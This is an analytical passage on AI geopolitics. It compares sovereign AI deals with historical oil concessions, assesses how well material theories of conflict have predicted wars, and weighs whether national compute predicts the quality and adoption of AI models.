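Many governments want their own AI, and foreign companies now sell it to them. Nvidia offers "sovereign" AI factories, and American cloud companies offer "sovereign" clouds that keep data inside a country or region. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these contracts with the concessions that gave British and American companies the right to extract oil in the Middle East.

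Oil companies also presented themselves as partners in building a nation. Aramco, then American-owned, called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership" and hired historians to help tell its story. In Iran, the company that became BP responded to disputes over oil with complicated royalty formulas. Yew and colleagues, drawing on the historian Katayoun Shafiee, argue that these formulas turned a political dispute about who should control the oil into a technical one about how to divide the profits.

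Such formulas also favoured the party that kept the accounts. Iran's concession of 1901 promised the government 16 per cent of the company's net profits. Suppose the oil earned a profit of 100, but the company sold it cheaply to its own refinery abroad, so that only 40 appeared in the accounts used to calculate Iran's share. Iran would then receive 6.4 instead of 16. Host governments that tax a data centre's profits face the same problem.

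Oil producers escaped many of these terms when they nationalised the industry in the 1970s, but they still depended on foreign experts. Companies had trained local people to operate particular machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in the training of AI developers. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, often with its own tools. Its NeMo software for building AI models is open source, but companies that use it in their products need a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip a year. At that price, licences for a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year.

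Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much usable skill a contract leaves behind. Saudi Aramco, now state-owned, already scores its suppliers on how much they pay and train Saudis and how much research they do in the country. A similar score for AI could distinguish engineers who can build and change a system from those who can only run one company's product.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the comparison. Oil companies came to buy something the host already had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Oil also exists only in certain places, while companies can in principle build AI anywhere. Yew and colleagues respond that AI companies may still take a great deal from the host, including electricity, data and the low-paid work of labelling that data.

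The differences matter most for nationalisation. Oil producers kept their oil when they took over the industry, and they acted together through OPEC, the exporters' organisation, while supplies were tight. A government that seized a data centre might never receive another shipment of chips. Leicht calls such a seizure "strategic suicide" in normal times, though he thinks a host might risk it by changing sides during a serious conflict between the United States and China.

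A host that wants more of the income is therefore more likely to negotiate for it before construction, as the Emirates did when they sought a fifth of the imported chips for G42, an Emirati company. Those chips would give G42 some rents of its own, but the country's rulers already rely largely on oil income. Income from compute would have to grow many times over before it changed how much the rulers need their citizens.

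## How well material theories have predicted conflict

A theory can explain past wars, match a pattern across many countries, or forecast what will happen next. Forecasting is the hardest of these, and it has been tried with few material theories of conflict.

Explaining the past is easiest because the researcher already knows which wars broke out. In 1921 John Bakeless argued that 14 of the 20 major wars between 1878 and 1918 had significant economic causes, often disputes over resources, as Acemoglu and colleagues note. But his count leaves out disputes that ended peacefully, so it can't show that resource disputes make war more likely. Explanations of single wars are hard to turn into forecasts. In the Chaco War of 1932–35, Paraguay and Bolivia fought over land that people wrongly believed to contain a lot of oil. If oil was a motive, a forecast based on where oil actually was would have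 missed the war.

### Significant results that forecast little

A statistically significant correlation can still be of little use for forecasting. Suppose researchers observe countries with oil for a combined 5,000 years and countries without it for another 5,000. Civil war breaks out 150 times in the first group and 50 times in the second. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large. But the yearly risk with oil is only 3 per cent, so the best guess for every country in every year is peace. A forecaster who predicted war every year in every country with oil would be right 150 times and wrong 4,850 times.

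Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, found that two of the most influential statistical models of civil war predicted few of the outbreaks in their own data. James Fearon and David Laitin's model, which included mountains and oil exports among the possible causes of war, estimated a risk above 50 per cent for none of its 107 outbreaks. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's model, which included a country's dependence on exporting primary commodities such as minerals and crops, did so for only 3 of its 46.

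A 50 per cent threshold is a severe test for something as rare as civil war. A warning that the risk had risen from 1 to 10 per cent would be useful but would fall below the threshold. But Ward and colleagues also removed the variables one at a time to see how much worse the predictions became, and removing some of the statistically significant ones made hardly any difference. They conclude that research had established little about the main causes of civil war beyond GDP per capita and population. They want researchers to test models on data not used to build them, since a model can fit chance patterns in its original data that will not recur.

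Fearon showed in *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War* that the commodity result disappeared when he filled in missing figures and made minor changes to how Collier and Hoeffler had divided up their data. Any remaining link was probably due to oil.

These models concern civil war, but the finding about oil near borders has the same limit. In Caselli and colleagues' study, even the riskiest pairs of neighbours had only about an 11 per cent chance of a dispute in a given year, so the most accurate yes-or-no forecast for every pair would still be "no dispute".

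### Testing history against random maps

Several material theories rest on what economists call persistence studies, which link a place's present to its distant past. Such studies have connected herding with revenge and a variable climate with trust. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly suspected that many of these links were illusions caused by geography. Kelly's paper *The Standard Errors of Persistence* tested 27 studies against "spatial noise", random values arranged so that nearby places resemble each other, as they do on real maps.

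In a later version of the paper, *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two unrelated random values, one for its "history" and one for its "modern outcome". Standard methods still found a correlation so strong that chance should produce it only once in 10,000 tries. In fact, one in ten pairs of random maps gave a result at least that strong. Because neighbouring towns resemble each other, 250 of them contain far less information than 250 unrelated towns would.

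Defenders of persistence research replied that Kelly had often tested only the first and simplest calculation in each study. One study found that Protestant areas of nineteenth-century Prussia were better educated. Random noise predicted education better than Protestantism did 56 per cent of the time in the simplest calculation, but only 1 per cent of the time once the defenders included all the study's controls for geography.

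The objection was fair, but most of the studies remain weak even when it is taken into account. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly adjusted 25 of them for broad geographical trends, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. Conley and Kelly then took a leading result with full controls from each of 30 studies and corrected it for both these trends and the similarity between neighbouring places. Only two results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

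The other 28 effects may still be real. Conley and Kelly stress that history's influence may be as strong as its proponents believe, but that these data cannot show it. Studies that follow change within places, such as those of the potato and the Nile floods, are less prone to this problem. The studies of herding and of climate and trust were not among the 30, but they compare places in much the same way, so the same caution applies to them.

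### Oil and water wars that did not come

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Michael Klare's *Resource Wars* (2001) named the Caspian Basin and the South China Sea as the most likely places for large-scale war over oil. Twenty-five years later, neither region has had such a war.

Klare chose places with real disputes. In July 2001 an Iranian warship drove a BP survey vessel out of Caspian waters that Azerbaijan also claimed. But in 2018 the five countries around the sea signed a convention on its legal status, leaving the division of parts of the seabed to later talks. Azerbaijan fought Armenia in 2020 and 2023 over Nagorno-Karabakh, which has no significant oil. Oil revenue helped pay for Azerbaijan's weapons, however, so Colgan's idea of petro-aggression fits those wars better than Klare's theory does.

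In May 2014, China moved an oil rig into South China Sea waters claimed by Vietnam. Ships from the two countries rammed each other for weeks, and China withdrew the rig in July. More recent clashes, mostly between China and the Philippines, have involved water cannon and collisions near reefs. Klare's forecast was good at identifying where there would be tension, but it did poorly at predicting war. It also gave no probability or deadline, so the absence of a war can never disprove it.

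Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then an Egyptian minister, predicted in 1980 that the next war in the region would be over the waters of the Nile. Ethiopia has since built a huge dam on the river's main tributary. It began filling the reservoir in 2020 and opened the dam in September 2025. Egypt called the dam a threat to its existence but has not attacked it.

The wider record also counts against the prediction that countries will fight wars over water. The geographer Aaron Wolf and colleagues recorded 1,831 interactions between countries over shared rivers from 1948 to 1999, and classed 1,228 as cooperative and 507 as hostile. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and its neighbours. Over the same period, countries signed 157 treaties about water.

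Treaties are an imperfect measure of peace, because governments sign them where there is something to dispute, and the stronger side may dictate the terms. Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile between themselves in 1959 without Ethiopia. Treaties can also fail. The Indus treaty of 1960 survived three wars between India and Pakistan, but India suspended it in April 2025 after militants killed tourists in Kashmir. Disputes over water also sometimes turn deadly, as in April 2021, when a quarrel at a shared water intake set off fighting between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in which more than 50 people died.

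Still, anyone who checked the conditions of a material theory would have predicted few water wars. To capture a river, a country has to hold the land upstream permanently. Bombing a full dam would flood everyone downstream, including Sudan in the case of the Nile. For small shortages, desalination costs far less than a war. At about 50 cents a cubic metre, a billion cubic metres a year costs $500 million. Desalination would not work for a total loss, since replacing Egypt's whole share of the Nile under the 1959 treaty, 55.5 billion cubic metres a year, would cost about $28 billion a year before pumping it inland. But it is easy to identify the missing condition after a war has failed to happen, and few of those who worried about water wars listed the conditions beforehand.

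### Institutions that reverse an endowment

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson offer the best-known alternative to explaining wealth by geography. In 2002 they compared former European colonies, using urbanization and population density to estimate how prosperous each had been in 1500. Places that were more prosperous in 1500 tend to be poorer now. India and the Aztec and Inca empires were richer than the lands that became the United States, Canada and Australia. If good land alone made countries rich, this order should not have reversed.

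They attribute the reversal to institutions. Where Europeans found large, wealthy populations, they took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Where they found few people, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property and limits on rulers. These protections mattered most in the nineteenth century, when growth depended on many people investing in new industries. An earlier paper, from 2001, argued that settlers built such institutions where fewer of them died of disease.

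The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The economist David Albouy pointed out in 2012 that the 2001 paper used death rates from other countries for 36 of its 64 countries. Conley and Kelly retested both papers' results with controls for latitude and world region. With these controls, if settler deaths had no effect, chance would produce a result as strong as the one they found about one time in four. For the reversal of fortune, it would do so one time in five. But these controls may be too strict. If North and South America differ because of the institutions colonists built there, controlling for region also removes part of what the theory explains.

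Chinese AI is also hard to explain with the theory. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that governments that concentrate power discourage innovation, and that growth under them eventually ends. China's government concentrates power, yet Chinese companies build the best AI models outside the United States. A defender can reply that catching up is easier than leading, and that the theory applies over decades. Institutions help explain where companies build data centres, but an absolute monarchy such as Abu Dhabi can grant permits as quickly as a democracy can.

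### Power through spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the formula for strategic goods, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that power passes to the country that best spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through its whole economy. He says most writers instead expect it to pass to the country that dominates the newest industry. In his account, spreading a technology depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

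Before the First World War, Germany made nearly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes and led the new chemical industry. The United States still pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to its wider use of machine tools and standard parts, and to the many mechanical engineers who spread them. In the late 1980s, Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to the wider adoption of computers by American businesses.

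Ding's main cases are three industrial revolutions with known winners, so other explanations can also fit them. For instance, the United States also had far more land and people than Germany. But Ding's theory usefully makes a different prediction about AI. A lead of a few months in the best models should matter little, and a country with weaker models could gain more power if its factories, hospitals and offices used them better.

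It also implies that power shifts slowly. In American factories, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of mechanical power in 1899 and took about twenty more years to reach half. If AI spreads at a similar pace, a rival will have less reason to fight a preventive war. AI software could spread much faster than motors, because users don't need to rebuild their factories to try it.

### Does compute predict the quality of models?

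The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China. If compute determined the quality of AI, American models should be far ahead of Chinese ones. They do lead, but estimates of the lead vary widely.

In April 2026 Stanford HAI judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Caixin Global (2026) gives Stanford's figure as 2.7 per cent. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October.

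Percentages like these depend heavily on the test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the Chinese company Moonshot released the model in October, it scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 3 points behind the leader. By early December the same model scored 47 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) explains that Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests in late October, with more real software engineering and more questions that it keeps private. American companies had also released new models in the meantime.

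Private test questions matter because developers can tune their models to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so public tests probably understate how far behind Chinese developers are.

Measuring the gap between models as a length of time makes different tests easier to compare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Epoch AI uses its own index to make a similar measurement for all Chinese models, open or not.

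| Measure | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin Global, citing Stanford | April 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, earlier tests (Willison) | October 2026 | 55 against 58 |
| Artificial Analysis, harder tests (祁) | December 2026 | 47 against 65 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
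| Raschka, best open-weight model, which is Chinese | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Chinese AI models seem to trail American ones by roughly three to ten months. China is about two years behind in compute, so compute correctly predicts which country leads but overstates by how much. A random guess between two countries would be right half the time, so predicting the leader correctly is weak evidence for the theory. America also has more capital and probably more of the top researchers, and either could explain its lead.

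Europe provides a little evidence that AI capability depends on material resources. It has little compute, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reported in June that the best model from Mistral, the leading European developer, ranked 114th in the world. But Ferguson also lists nine constraints on the AI race, and only some are material. Several are, such as chip factories and electricity. Others include elite engineers, whose number Ferguson puts in the hundreds, and the financial markets' ability to raise as much as $9 trillion over five years.

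Comparing companies is a better test, because there are more of them and they share some laws and markets. Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot, but in Raschka's comparison its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon rents much of its compute to others, including Anthropic, and may have put little of the rest into Ergo, which is a reason not to judge a company's models by how many chips it owns.

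The trend since 2025 does not follow compute closely either. America's share of new compute rose in the first half of 2026, while the performance gap shrank on Bloomberg Intelligence's measure. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, even though their developers had much more compute. He added that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open models with similar scores, so the scores may understate their advantage.

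Extra compute may take months to have an effect, because developers must first install the chips and train models on them. The wider gap in December could be the first sign of this delayed effect. 祁 suggests that American companies are pulling ahead by using AI to improve AI, while making it harder for rivals to learn from their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models might come to lag by at most nine months. If AI systems take over more of the research, extra chips could partly replace extra researchers, and compute would become a better predictor than it has been.

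Current evidence suggests that a country needs a lot of compute to compete at the frontier, but that its share of the world's compute poorly predicts how far ahead or behind its models will be.

### Does compute predict adoption?

The amount of compute in a country predicts even less well how many of its people use AI. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI tools, the highest rate in the world. The United States, which hosted most of the world's compute, came 24th with about 28 per cent. People in Norway or Singapore can use models that run in Virginia, so their countries don't need a large stock of chips for them to use AI.

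These figures come mainly from data on Microsoft's products, so they are unreliable for China. They also count anyone who uses AI at all, whereas Ding's theory concerns how thoroughly businesses build a technology into their work. A country where everyone occasionally uses a chatbot might gain less power than one where a quarter of companies have reorganised production around AI.

Ding has argued that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. Its government seems to want to change this, and in August 2025 it set a target of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. If China met such targets and its productivity then grew faster than America's, even though it had fewer chips and slightly weaker models, that would be strong evidence for Ding's theory over one based on compute. Four years after ChatGPT's release, it is too early to tell.

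### Predictions and events since 2022

The main mechanisms can also be checked against events from 2022 to late 2026, though this is closer to a rough review than a scientific test. The predictions in the table below are again inferences from the theories, written after the events, and hindsight makes it easy to choose an inference that fits. For example, if Iran had spared the Gulf's data centres in 2026, a defender of the theory about unequal endowments could have argued that captured chips are useless to an attacker and that the theory therefore predicted peace.

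The period is also too short for the absence of war to prove much. Suppose the chance of a war over chips is 2 per cent a year under one theory and 0.5 per cent under its rival. The chance of four years without such a war is then 92 per cent (0.98⁴) under the first theory and 98 per cent (0.995⁴) under the second. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after four years of peace, lower the first theory's probability only from 50 to 48 per cent.

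There are also few independent cases. Most of the evidence comes from one dispute between the American and Chinese governments, so a single fact about them, such as their nuclear weapons or President Trump's liking for deals, could explain several cases at once.

Researchers can test material theories against each other by recording, before events happen, where the theories' forecasts differ. For example, American companies might find other suppliers of rare-earth magnets while trade with China keeps growing. Hirschman's argument about dependence predicts that Washington would then tighten its chip controls, because China could do less harm by withholding magnets. The view that trade promotes peace predicts that Washington would hold back to protect that trade.

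In the table, "right" means only that events matched the prediction. The last column gives another explanation for the same events.

| Mechanism | What it would have predicted | What happened | Score | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity leads to predation | Countries short of compute use force to get it | They rented and smuggled chips and trained models more efficiently | Wrong | Buying is cheaper than fighting |
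| Circumscription | Buyers with poor alternatives accept the supplier's terms | G42 gave up Chinese hardware to keep access to American chips | Right | Ordinary market power |
| Capture | Nobody invades for chip factories that they could not run | China did not invade Taiwan | Right so far | Fear of war with the United States |
| Unequal endowments close together | Neighbours with little compute attack those with more | Iran hit data centres in the Emirates, but to deny them to others, not to own them | Right target, wrong motive | Iran was attacking countries that hosted American forces |
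| Changing value of the stock | Growth makes compute less tempting if demand is inelastic, more tempting if it is elastic | The stock grew fast and nobody attacked to take it | Unclear, because the long-run elasticity is unknown | Compute is hard to capture at any price |
| Preventive war | The country falling behind attacks or sabotages the leader | The American lead in compute grew, with no known Chinese attack on an AI project | Not so far | Nuclear deterrence, or Ding's view that power shifts slowly |
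| Trade promotes peace | Governments protect profitable trade | Both restricted it for three years, then agreed a truce | Mostly wrong | Both put security before sales |
| Unequal dependence | The side that depends more gives way | Washington eased some chip restrictions when magnets ran short | Right | Trump treated chips as something to trade |
| Control of hubs | Governments use chokepoints to watch rivals and cut them off | Washington restricted chips, machines and cloud access, and Beijing restricted rare earths | Right | Any government in a serious dispute uses the tools it has |
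| Trade expectations | Fear of being cut off leads to substitutes, and eventually to force | China built substitutes but did not use force | Half right | China wanted its own chip industry before the controls |
| Resource income | Rulers who live on compute become less accountable and more aggressive | No government yet lives on income from compute | Untested | None needed yet |
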